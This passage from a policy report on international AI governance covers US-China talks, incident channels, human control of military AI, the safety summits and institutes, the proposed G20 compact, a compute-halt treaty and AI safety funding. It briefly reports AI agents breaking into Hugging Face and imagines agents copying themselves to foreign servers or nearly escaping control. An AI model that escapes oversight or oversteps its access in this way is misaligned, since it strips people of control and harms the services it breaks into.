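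Neither passage defines an incident. If an agent built by a company in Hangzhou copied itself to servers in Ohio, the Chinese government might see a software fault for the company to fix, while the US government might see an attack. The published texts would not require either government to contact the other. In November Bessent said that each government should be able to warn the other quickly if a model from its own country was involved in a serious incident. But public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

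The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel if an automated system caused a military accident, because soldiers would need to find out quickly whether a commander had ordered the attack.

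Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, soon wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. The Trump administration therefore seems willing to exchange information with China, but not to accept an international body that could restrain American companies.

### The November meeting in Shenzhen

Bessent had said the dialogue was under way by 11 November, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

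China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the dialogue, the incident channel or military decisions. It was Bessent who told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

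Bessent described the agreement in three ways. He first spoke of "any" military decisions, then said that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the last might not. The last version would also allow a general to approve an operation and leave every later decision to machines. "Involved" could mean giving an order or just watching a screen.

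The table separates the written commitments from the statements.

| Subject | US government in writing | Chinese government in writing | What officials said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | Announced in September | Announced in September | Bessent said in November that it had started |
| Incident channel | Announced in September | Announced in September | Bessent described prompt warnings of serious incidents |
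| Human control of AI in general | Not in the September passage on AI | In China's account of Shenzhen | Xi said it in Washington and Shenzhen |
| Human role in military decisions | No published text appears to include it | Not in China's account of Shenzhen | Bessent announced it on 20 November |

China may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but its silence is a reason for caution, because it confirmed the narrower agreement on nuclear weapons in 2024. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the new agreement would work. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, where they could put the agreement in writing.

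### Whether competition rules out cooperation

Many people in both countries think that restraint would only help the other side. ChinaTechNews reports that Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage, while Chinese state-backed media accused Dario Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States. These suspicions make it harder for either government to propose a limit without appearing to seek an advantage.

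A hypothetical example shows when this reasoning works. Two states can each race to build advanced AI or hold back. A state that races alone gains 20 points, and its rival loses 20. A loss of control takes 100 points from each state and becomes more likely as more states race.

| Choice | Chance of disaster | Score for a state that races | Score for a state that holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5% | | −5 |
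| One races | 15% | 20 − 15 = 5 | −20 − 15 = −35 |
| Both race | 30% | −30 | |

Each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing scores 5 instead of −5 if the rival holds back, and −30 instead of −35 if the rival races. Both therefore race and score −30, when they could have scored −5 by both holding back. They share an interest in avoiding disaster, but it does not produce restraint unless each can trust the other or check what it does.

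Now suppose each state loses 300 points if control is lost. A state that races alone scores 20 − 45 = −25, while two states that hold back score −15 each. If its rival races, a state scores −65 by holding back and −90 by racing too. Each state now prefers to hold back, even without an agreement. The argument from competition therefore depends heavily on how bad the two governments think a loss of control would be, and on how much racing adds to the danger. A leader who regards the danger as a conspiracy, for example, has little reason to slow down.

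Much useful cooperation also requires no restraint from either country. A warning about an escaped AI agent reveals little about how to build a better one, and the country receiving the warning could use it to protect its hospitals and banks. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war, and remained rivals for decades.

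The talks in November fit this pattern. Three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, but that human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition". Competition does not rule out all cooperation, but it is a stronger reason to doubt that the two countries would agree to slow down, because the American government treats its lead as protection.

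The new AI channel could fail when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous, because either government may refuse to answer when relations are bad. In February 2023, for example, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

### What each side could verify

The two governments could easily test the incident channel by sending messages through it, but neither could check that the other reports every incident. A victim may notice a break-in, but only the developer may know that an agent nearly escaped. A government must also hear about an incident from its own companies before it can report it, and the early-warning system that the US task force is building relies on voluntary reports.

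Promises about military decisions are even harder to verify. A country can count its rival's missile silos by satellite, but it can't tell from outside whether a drone waited for a human order. Each army could explain its procedures to the other or demonstrate them in an exercise, but it could change the software the next day. Reliable checks would probably require access to weapons systems that neither side would show a rival.

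American testers can learn a lot about public Chinese models because many leading Chinese developers publish the weights. CAISI can download these models and test them without their safeguards. China cannot do this with the leading closed American models, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs in China. However, American companies publish more about their safety tests than Chinese companies do, and outside groups such as METR report on some of the American companies' internal models. Neither government can see most of what the other country's companies use internally.

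The two countries can also check on each other by tracking computing power. Large data centres are visible from space and use a lot of electricity, so each country can roughly estimate the other's capacity. But satellite images cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. US export licences also record which American chips Chinese companies may buy. The best chip available to them under these licences is the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few because China is trying to build its own. As China relies more on its own chips, the United States will learn less from the licences. An agreement to limit training would therefore need inspectors, or hardware that could report on its own use without revealing company secrets. Neither government has publicly offered to accept either.

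## International reports, summits and the proposed G20 agreement

In November 2023 the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they accepted that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. Since then, governments have held three more summits and set up a scientific report, two UN bodies and a network of AI safety institutes, but none of these can stop a developer from building or releasing a model. Andy Burnham hopes to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20, a group of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union.

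### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The 28 countries and the EU at the Bletchley Park summit commissioned a shared review of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report. This was their most useful decision, though they did not agree on any rules.

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, promised to define in advance the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. This is the only promise from the summits that could require a company to stop, and it prompted several companies to write safety frameworks. But each company sets its own level, and nobody can enforce the promise.

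RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes the February 2025 summit as a signal of commitment to accelerating AI, with little remaining interest in regulation. Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. According to Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, the United States and Britain did not, complaining that it lacked "operational clarity" and neglected national security. The summit's main contribution on extreme risk was to draw attention to the first edition of the International AI Safety Report.

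The second edition served the same purpose at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. In his foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, linked safety to inclusion and asked for fair access to computing power and data. This is a reasonable priority for countries that build few advanced models and worry about being left behind. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that in a UN consultation, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first.

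Safety returned to the agenda after AI agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, but so far this has led mostly to speeches and plans for further talks. Britain hosted the first summit, then refused to sign the summit declaration in Paris and removed "safety" from its institute's name. It now proposes the most ambitious agreement.

### How the International AI Safety Report is made

Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and leads its team of more than 30 writers. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The writers then send a full draft to a panel of government nominees, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decide which comments to accept, so a government can object to a finding but cannot delete it. In return, they make no policy recommendations. Britain commissioned the report, and the UK's AI Security Institute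 and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, provide staff to run the process. No budget appears to have been published.

The panel for the second edition has nominees from 29 countries, including China, and from the EU, the UN and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The United States was on the panel for the first edition, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), but is not listed for the second. Many American researchers still contributed, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the draft. But the US government, which has the most influence over frontier developers, no longer has a nominee who could vouch for the findings at home.

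In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control, but found that experts disagree widely about how likely such an outcome is. They also thought AI progress could accelerate dramatically before 2030 if AI began to speed up AI research. By November, METR had concluded that this was probably already happening at Anthropic.

An annual report goes out of date quickly when AI is advancing this fast. The February edition says that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By June, METR's hardest software tasks could no longer measure the limits of the best models. Two short updates came out between the first and second editions, and more frequent updates would help.

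### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Bengio helps lead both the panel and the safety report, but they have different responsibilities.

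| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | UN global dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate from | Countries at Bletchley Park | UN General Assembly | UN General Assembly |
| Who takes part | Independent writers, with advice from government nominees | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | Governments, with companies, researchers and civil society |
| Subject | New risks from the most capable models | Benefits, risks and effects of non-military AI | Safety, help for poorer countries, and how national rules fit together |
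| Duration | No fixed end | Three years | Geneva in July 2026 and one more meeting |

The second edition of the safety report dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. Nearly all of the report concerns advanced AI, but much of it is about jobs, fraud and people's dependence on chatbots. The UN panel covers more topics than the report but was bolder about loss of control in its September findings. The panel excludes military AI, which is a serious gap because automated weapons could contribute both to a seizure of power and to an accidental war.

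The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every country. Several participants in a Brookings discussion considered the Geneva meeting the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance, while others found it abstract. The United States opposed the project from the start, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, have also been building their own groups. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. None of them was Western, and some participants in the Brookings discussion dismissed the organization as being for show. The American group, Pax Silica, had 24 signatories by then and mainly aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Neither group is likely to restrain a dangerous model, and a country that joins one for access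 to technology may be reluctant to criticize the group's sponsor.

### The network of safety institutes

Government testers have their own network, which grew out of the Seoul summit. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, again dropping the word "safety", and Britain's institute became its coordinator.

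The members test models together mainly to find out whether their methods work. In July 2025, for example, they examined how to test AI agents for leaks of sensitive information and for cybersecurity risks. Two laboratories can get different results from the same model if they give it different tools, instructions or amounts of time, so governments have to agree on these details before they can accept one another's tests.

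Most of the institutes are small. Canada's has C$50 million over five years, Australia's A$29.9 million over four, and Singapore's S$10 million a year. Per year, each has less than a tenth of the £66 million that the British institute reported in 2025. Japan's employs about 23 people. The network cannot make a company hand over a model or delay a release, and China is not a member. It could still be the most practical starting point for an inspection system, because the United States already belongs to it.

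### What the Manchester Compact would contain

Burnham first offered Britain in September as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). He added detail on 30 November, after the AI Security Institute warned him about self-improving AI. The Prime Minister's Office lists four "guardrails", covering control, openness, independent checks and public benefit. Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree to them in Manchester in November 2027.

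The guardrails describe good outcomes but don't yet specify what a company or government should do. The table suggests what each guardrail would need before an outsider could check it.

| Guardrail | What would make it checkable |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | A minimum share of agents' work that companies must monitor, and a timed drill in which a company shuts down all its agents while an evaluator watches |
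| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | A definition of an incident that includes escapes in which nobody is hurt, a deadline, and a named office in each country to receive reports |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Rules on who counts as independent, a right to see models that companies use only internally, and a penalty for refusing |
| AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Agreed tests of safeguards against biological and cyber misuse; "a force for good" is too vague to test |

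New York's 72-hour deadline and the EU's five-day rule for serious breaches are already law and could serve as models for incident reports. The first guardrail is the hardest to turn into a rule because researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model will do what people want in untested situations.

The AI Security Institute has promised standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. They will be proposals "for discussion", and other governments will have about two weeks at most to study them. The standards may fill in parts of the table, but a technical standard only specifies how to measure something. Governments would still have to decide which results are unacceptable and what happens to a company that gets one.

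Someone would also have to check that governments kept their promises. When Gordon Brown chaired the G20 in 2009, after the financial crisis, its members created the Financial Stability Board. The board sets standards for banks and other financial firms and reviews whether countries follow them. It cannot fine a country, but a bad review is embarrassing and may worry investors. A similar board for AI could review whether each country had a working incident office and was giving evaluators the access it had promised.

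The United States would probably oppose such a board. In September it asked the G20 not to create any new institutions for governing AI, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). The G20 works by consensus, so one member can block an agreement or weaken its wording. Burnham could get around the objection by asking the existing network of institutes to do the reviews, though China would then have to join the network or accept its reviews as a non-member.

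### Whether the G20 is the right place

Unlike the EU and the network of institutes, the G20 includes every country that is home to a leading AI developer. It cannot compel its members, but Stan points out that its wording still matters because governments cite it when they write their own rules. An agreed definition of an AI incident would therefore be worth having even if the rest of the compact failed.

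Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* argues that very different governments are starting to agree about the worst dangers, citing frontier risk frameworks in China and the United Arab Emirates and laws in Brazil and South Korea. A government can agree to a list of dangers without giving anything up, but it could lose a technological lead if it let foreign inspectors see an unreleased model.

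A smaller coalition could move faster. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that in June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to set rules and standards. It could cover most of the strongest models. But if it excluded China, its members would fear losing their lead by slowing down, and open Chinese models would match many of the dangerous abilities of the members' models within months. The coalition could agree on how to test models and report incidents, but a lasting limit on development would require China's participation.

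Burnham's timetable is another weakness. He told Parliament that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act, according to The Straits Times. Yet Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants international principles before a British AI law and has set no date for a bill. Waiting makes some sense if a British law would clash with a later agreement, but a duty to report incidents and admit evaluators would fit almost any version of the compact. Britain could also more easily ask other countries to impose such duties if it had already done so itself.

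### Proposals for a treaty or a halt

Many scientists and campaigners want much stronger measures. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 100,000 people have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The statement is only a sentence or two long and doesn't specify any limits or inspections.

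The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent supporters, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that they would never allow. With less than a month left, governments have not agreed on any. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones spoke as a signatory of the call in a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). More than 100 British parliamentarians have backed ControlAI's campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

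The most detailed plan for a halt is a draft agreement from November 2025 by researchers at MIRI. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold and a tenth of the EU's, and require oversight of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners of more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in declared sites that inspectors could monitor. The United States and China would lead the coalition enforcing the agreement.

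The chip limit makes cheating slow. Suppose someone hides 16 of these chips, and each performs about 10^15 operations a second and is busy 40% of the time. Reaching the training limit would take

10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 40%) = 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years.

The limit would become less effective as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then after three years a run at the limit would match one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 operations today. MIRI's researchers would also prohibit research that makes training more efficient. That would close the loophole, but research is much harder to police than a data centre, because a few people can come up with a useful idea without special equipment. The ban would also restrict what scientists may study and publish, which many people who would accept limits on chips might reject.

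Opponents also argue that a halt would hand the lead to whichever country cheated, and Amodei doubts that a halt is feasible. Supporters reply that only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, which gives governments a point of control, and that no country would win if humans lost control of AI. Chinese and Western scientists similarly warned of "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity" in a joint statement from Venice in 2024, quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Supporters argue persuasively that both countries should want a halt, but they don't show that either could detect cheating in time.

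A halt would also delay benefits such as new medicines. Under MIRI's draft, people could keep using existing models, so they would lose only what better ones might have done. Whether a halt is worth that loss depends on how dangerous the better models would be. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved will see a halt as a waste of lives, while someone who expects the next few generations of models to escape control will think almost any delay is justified.

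No major government appears to support a halt, and the United States will not accept even a new G20 committee on AI. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global governance may become politically possible only in a crisis. Governments in a crisis will use whatever is ready, which is a good reason to draft a treaty and develop inspection methods now. But it would be reckless to count on getting a useful warning. The break-in at Hugging Face was a warning that did fairly little harm, and more than four months later it has not led to a binding international rule.

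## How much money and how many people, compared with AI development

The private funders in Manifund's November 2026 table expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, up from $566 million in 2025. The most detailed public count of people in the field, from September 2025, is about 1,100 full-time equivalents. Both figures need correcting for a fair comparison with what companies spend on building AI.

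### Private money

Manifund warns that its table lists some money in two rows and that many of the figures are guesses. The corrections below subtract everything a sceptic could reasonably question from the sum of the rows for 2026.

| Step | Taken off | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of Manifund's rows | | $1,852 million |
| Money that may appear twice | $50 million | $1,802 million |
| Biosecurity, in case Coefficient Giving's $1 billion includes it | $150 million | $1,652 million |
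| Targets above what four funders have shown they can give or raise | $370 million | $1,282 million |
| Later years of three large grants | $187 million | $1,095 million |

Double counting has little effect on the total. Dustin Moskovitz gave about $34 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, and that money may also be included in Coefficient Giving's $1 billion. BlueDot's $11 million in grants comes partly from Coefficient Giving, and smaller overlaps amount to about $5 million.

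The biosecurity correction is probably unnecessary, since Coefficient Giving reports its biosecurity grants separately.

The largest correction replaces the amounts four funders hope for with firmer numbers. It counts $130 million for the OpenAI Foundation instead of $250 million, and the $60 million Astralis had raised by August instead of its $100 million target. For Longview and Macroscopic, it uses what they gave in 2025. This probably understates Longview's giving, since Longview expects to direct substantially more this year.

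The last correction is to separate commitments from spending. Coefficient Giving's grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI total $298 million. Redwood's grant covers two years and Epoch's covers three. If Resolution's also covers three, about $111 million of the total is for the first year.

Private funding for 2026 is therefore between $1.1 billion and $1.85 billion. The lower figure is closer to what researchers can spend this year, and the higher is closer to what funders hope to commit. Neither includes the much larger sums that might come later from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic.

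The 2025 total needs less correction, falling to about $480 million without the $85 million from Coefficient Giving's general fund for catastrophic risks. Much of that paid for work other than research. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million for technical AI safety, up from $46 million in 2024. The 2025 figure is less than half of the $351 million Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and field-building together. A total that counts only technical research is therefore much smaller than one that also includes training programmes and computer security.

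Toby Ord estimated that the world spent $10 million to $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. Even the cautious total for 2026 is at least 22 times as much.

### Government money

Governments' safety budgets are much smaller. The British, American, Canadian, Australian and Singaporean institutes have together had up to about $120 million a year, most of it in Britain.

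The total could be as high as $300 million if Britain's institute spent all of its additional £120 million in one year. That total includes a rough allowance for the EU's AI Office, Japan's institute and Britain's Safeguarded AI programme. China does not appear to publish a figure.

*Safety Research & Resources*, an online collection of estimates, puts funding for government programmes at about $160 million. This appears to be the sum of $10 million for the United States, $100 million for Britain and $50 million for Canada. But Canada's money covers five years, so the total mixes annual budgets with longer ones.

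Private and government funding together total between $1.2 billion and $2.2 billion in 2026. This excludes AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, which they do not publish.

### People

The 2025 headcount found about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in the same author's 2022 estimate. It was based on a search for organizations that work on AI safety, done partly with an AI research tool. The staff numbers for each organization were rough estimates from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and recent publications.

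An increase from 400 to 1,100 in three years is growth of about 40% a year, but part of it comes from a more complete list. Based on the new data, the technical side appears to have grown by 21% a year. A reader of the study noticed that the study had also raised the estimates for earlier years, and suggested that the latest count might be too low by 50% to 100% for the same reason.

The count is too high in some places and too low in others. It includes 25 people at a Cambridge research centre, although a staff member said that perhaps a quarter of the work there is relevant to advanced AI. It includes ten at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where a member estimated 18. It also misses many Chinese groups, and academics who work on safety without calling it that.

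The biggest uncertainty is inside the AI companies. The headcount gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind 105 people between them. In March 2026 a Bloomberg columnist counted about 373 at those three companies and xAI, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. Using the columnist's figure instead would raise the total to

1,100 − 105 + 373 = 1,368.

However, the columnist did not define "safety job". Researchers who study deception by models and staff who remove abusive content might both count, although only the first group works mainly on extreme risk.

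No comparable count for 2026 appears to exist. If technical staff grew by another 21% and non-technical staff by 30%, roughly the rate the study found for them, the 2025 total would have reached

600 × 1.21 + 500 × 1.30 = 1,376

by September 2026. If the original count was 50% to 100% too low, the total would be between 2,100 and 2,800. The field therefore probably has between 1,400 and 2,800 full-time equivalents.

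### What AI development costs

Spending on AI development can be measured in several ways, and the choice of measure changes the comparison more than any of the corrections above. The table divides four of these measures by combined private and government safety funding in the same year.

| Measure of AI activity | Amount | Dollars for each dollar of safety money |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter 2026 rate | $68 billion a year | 31 to 57 |
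| Venture capital for AI companies, 2025 | $258.7 billion | 380 to 430 |
| Capital spending planned by four large companies, 2026 | about $650 billion | 300 to 540 |
| Worldwide spending on AI, 2026 | $2.52 trillion | 1,100 to 2,100 |

The table's revenue figure for Anthropic is four times the $17 billion the company reported for the third quarter. The capital spending figure comes from plans Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had announced by February. The figures for venture capital and worldwide spending are from *The AI Race* (2026), a website that collects industry statistics.

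None of these figures is a research budget. Much of the revenue covers the cost of answering customers' questions. Capital spending buys data centres that will run for years and serve customers as well as train models. The worldwide figure probably counts some money more than once, because a business may pay Anthropic, which pays a cloud company, which buys chips from Nvidia.

The comparison also leaves out safety work inside companies. If the 373 people in the columnist's count cost $1 million to $3 million each, including computing power, they would raise safety spending by $0.4 billion to $1.1 billion. Capital spending would then be about 200 to 400 times as large.

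Other published ratios are higher. Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* gives about 700 to 1 for 2025 counting only private investment in AI, and 1,400 to 1 with the capital spending of all the big technology companies. If its figure for private investment is close to the venture capital in the table, Globaia's own estimate of safety spending must be around $370 million, well below the corrected 2025 total.

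*Safety Research & Resources* gives a ratio of 10,000 to 1. Even on the lowest estimate of safety money, this would mean that the world is spending

10,000 × $1.2 billion = $12 trillion

on AI development this year. That is nearly five times the broadest measure in the table. The ratio may have looked more plausible when there was less safety money, but nobody should use it now.

A ratio of several hundred to one is still very large, but safety work and AI development have different costs. Someone proving a theorem about AI debate, for instance, doesn't need a data centre. The ratio therefore doesn't imply that safety spending should rise several hundredfold.

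### Nuclear weapons and pandemics

The 2023 statement on extinction risk put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so spending on those dangers offers another comparison. Coefficient Giving committed $65 million to biosecurity in 2025, less than a fifth of what it committed to AI safety.

Governments give AI safety a lower priority than other catastrophic risks. The US Energy Department's programme to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and materials has had a budget of around $2.5 billion a year in recent years. That is more than all private and government funding for AI safety, even on the highest estimate. In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that preparing for pandemics would take another $10.5 billion a year in international funding, on top of what countries already spent.

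These older fields include expensive tasks with no equivalent in AI safety, such as guarding uranium and stockpiling vaccines. Governments have also had decades to create agencies and budget lines for them. Still, a government that took the 2023 statement literally would have to explain why AI safety gets a few per cent of the money.

### Whether the spending is too small

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers proposed in the journal *Science* that technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. No leading company appears to be close to that share. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that companies' investment in safety jobs looks "like a rounding error" compared with the money for making their systems more powerful.

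The 373 safety staff counted by the columnist Olson make up 3.4% of the more than 11,000 staff at the four companies. OpenAI had about 200 safety staff, while xAI reportedly had two or three. If Anthropic's recent transfers to safety work came to 150 people and nothing else changed, the overall share would rise to 4.8%. But OpenAI was planning to nearly double its workforce this year, according to Mentat, so safety staff could become a smaller share of its workforce even if it hired more of them.

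A third of 11,000 is about 3,700 people, which is probably more than the whole field has today. Since that many experienced safety researchers do not exist, the companies would have to retrain people who now make models more capable, as Anthropic is starting to do.

The same proposal applied to money would also transform the field. Suppose that Anthropic spends half of its revenue on research. A third of that would be

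$17 billion × 50% ÷ 3 = $2.8 billion

in a single quarter, more than every outside funder and government together will spend on safety in the whole year. Philanthropy could not supply money on this scale for every leading developer, at least until Anthropic's and OpenAI's shareholders start giving much more.

Nobody has shown why the proposed one-third is the right share. A company could also meet the target by relabelling work it would do anyway, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably. The target would mean much more if an outside evaluator checked what the company counted.

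Still, the figures support the basic complaint against the companies. Several of their leaders signed the 2023 statement, and a company that believed the statement would probably devote more than one in 30 jobs to safety.

### Whether a rich lobby is behind the concern

Trump's adviser David Sacks thinks too much money goes to AI safety. In November 2025 he argued that donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI, and he called the groups responsible a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that support strictly regulating advanced AI or halting its development.

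Weiss-Blatt traces much of the money to a few people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Fortune (2025) reports that they include Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of FTX. It also reports her estimate that together they contributed more than $1 billion. Her map of the network now gives a total of $2.879 billion.

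That total is believable. Trace, a database that Manifund launched in August, lists $3.5 billion in AI safety funding from more than 800 funders, with grants going back to 2007. Weiss-Blatt is also right that a few donors dominate. In a more recent report, a conservative group claims that the network has spent $5.9 billion. That figure is hard to believe unless it includes spending on other causes, because Coefficient Giving has directed only about $7 billion to all its causes since 2014.

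Not all of the $2.879 billion is lobbying money, because the network she describes includes donors who pay for technical research, such as mathematical work on AI debate. The money that goes directly into elections is easier to identify. Curi reported $48 million in October, which is about 4% of the cautious estimate of private funding for 2026. Think tanks and campaign groups also try to influence policy, so the full share spent on influencing policy is higher, but nobody has published a reliable breakdown.

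The AI industry also has far more money than safety groups. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $2.879 billion in revenue in about 16 days. But safety groups and their allies outspent the industry's political committees in the 2026 elections.

None of this shows whether donors created the public's concern. Advertising and research grants have probably made more people aware of extreme risks. But AI agents did break into Hugging Face, and voters can worry about jobs or electricity prices without prompting from donors. An argument's funding sources are a good reason to check it carefully, but they are not enough to determine whether it is true.

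### Whether the money should go to present needs

Other critics think the money would do more good elsewhere. Envisioning describes a debate over whether donors should spend on "speculative future risks" or on global health, poverty and climate change.

Coefficient Giving is increasing its funding for both global health and AI safety this year, which weakens the suggestion that AI has crowded out causes such as global health. Its health grants have saved more than 100,000 lives, according to its 2025 letter. But it also acknowledges in the letter that it has made "some zero-sum budget decisions" between its causes. AI safety received about a third of the money it directed in 2025, and some of that could have gone to health programs instead, such as buying mosquito nets.

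A rough calculation shows what AI safety would have to achieve to be the better use. Suppose that the best health charities save a life for $5,000, and that the world spends $2 billion a year on AI safety for ten years. The same money spent on health would save

$20 billion ÷ $5,000 = 4 million lives.

A catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would kill about 800 million people. To save as many lives on average, AI safety work would have to reduce the chance of such a catastrophe by

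4 million ÷ 800 million = 0.5 percentage points.

Globaia reports that a 2026 panel put the chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 5%. If the panel is right, safety work would have to remove a tenth of that danger to match the health charities in lives saved. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% should prefer the health charities, because even perfect safety work could not save enough lives. Someone who cares a lot about future generations would accept a much smaller reduction in the risk of extinction, since extinction would also prevent those generations from existing.

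Nobody knows whether $20 billion would remove a tenth of the danger. This is the hardest part of the case for AI safety spending, because safety researchers cannot count the catastrophes they prevent the way a health charity can count the children it saves from malaria. The uncertainty is a reason to fund both health charities and AI safety, as Coefficient Giving does, and to favour safety projects whose results someone can check.

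A related objection is that AI already harms people through fraud, discrimination and dependence on chatbots. Some work can address both present and extreme risks. Better monitoring of AI agents, for example, might detect scams now and a model escaping human control later. But testing models for weapons knowledge doesn't help someone whom a hiring algorithm has unfairly rejected, so governments need separate money for problems like discrimination.

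### What more money could buy

More money would still help some groups. One commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* named five organizations, including METR and Apollo, that could each make good use of another $10 million. Together that would be

5 × $10 million = $50 million,

or less than 5% of the cautious estimate for 2026. Funders could easily afford this, so at least for established groups the problem seems to be how long decisions take.

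Experienced people are now scarcer than money in much of the field. Private funding has roughly doubled since 2025, even on the cautious estimate, while the number of people working in the field has probably grown by about a quarter. In its 2025 letter, Coefficient Giving said technical safety had lacked both funding and talent early that year. By September 2026, Coefficient Giving was limited mainly by its own staff's time.

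Money can solve part of the staffing problem. Companies pay some safety researchers millions of dollars a year, and Coefficient Giving is encouraging the groups it funds to offer higher salaries. If nonprofits hired 100 senior people from AI companies at $2 million each, it would cost

100 × $2 million = $200 million a year.

They could afford that in 2026, but in 2025 it would have taken more than 40% of the corrected total. Hiring from safety teams, however, would mostly move scarce people between employers. To enlarge the field, funders also have to pay to train newcomers, which may not produce results for years.

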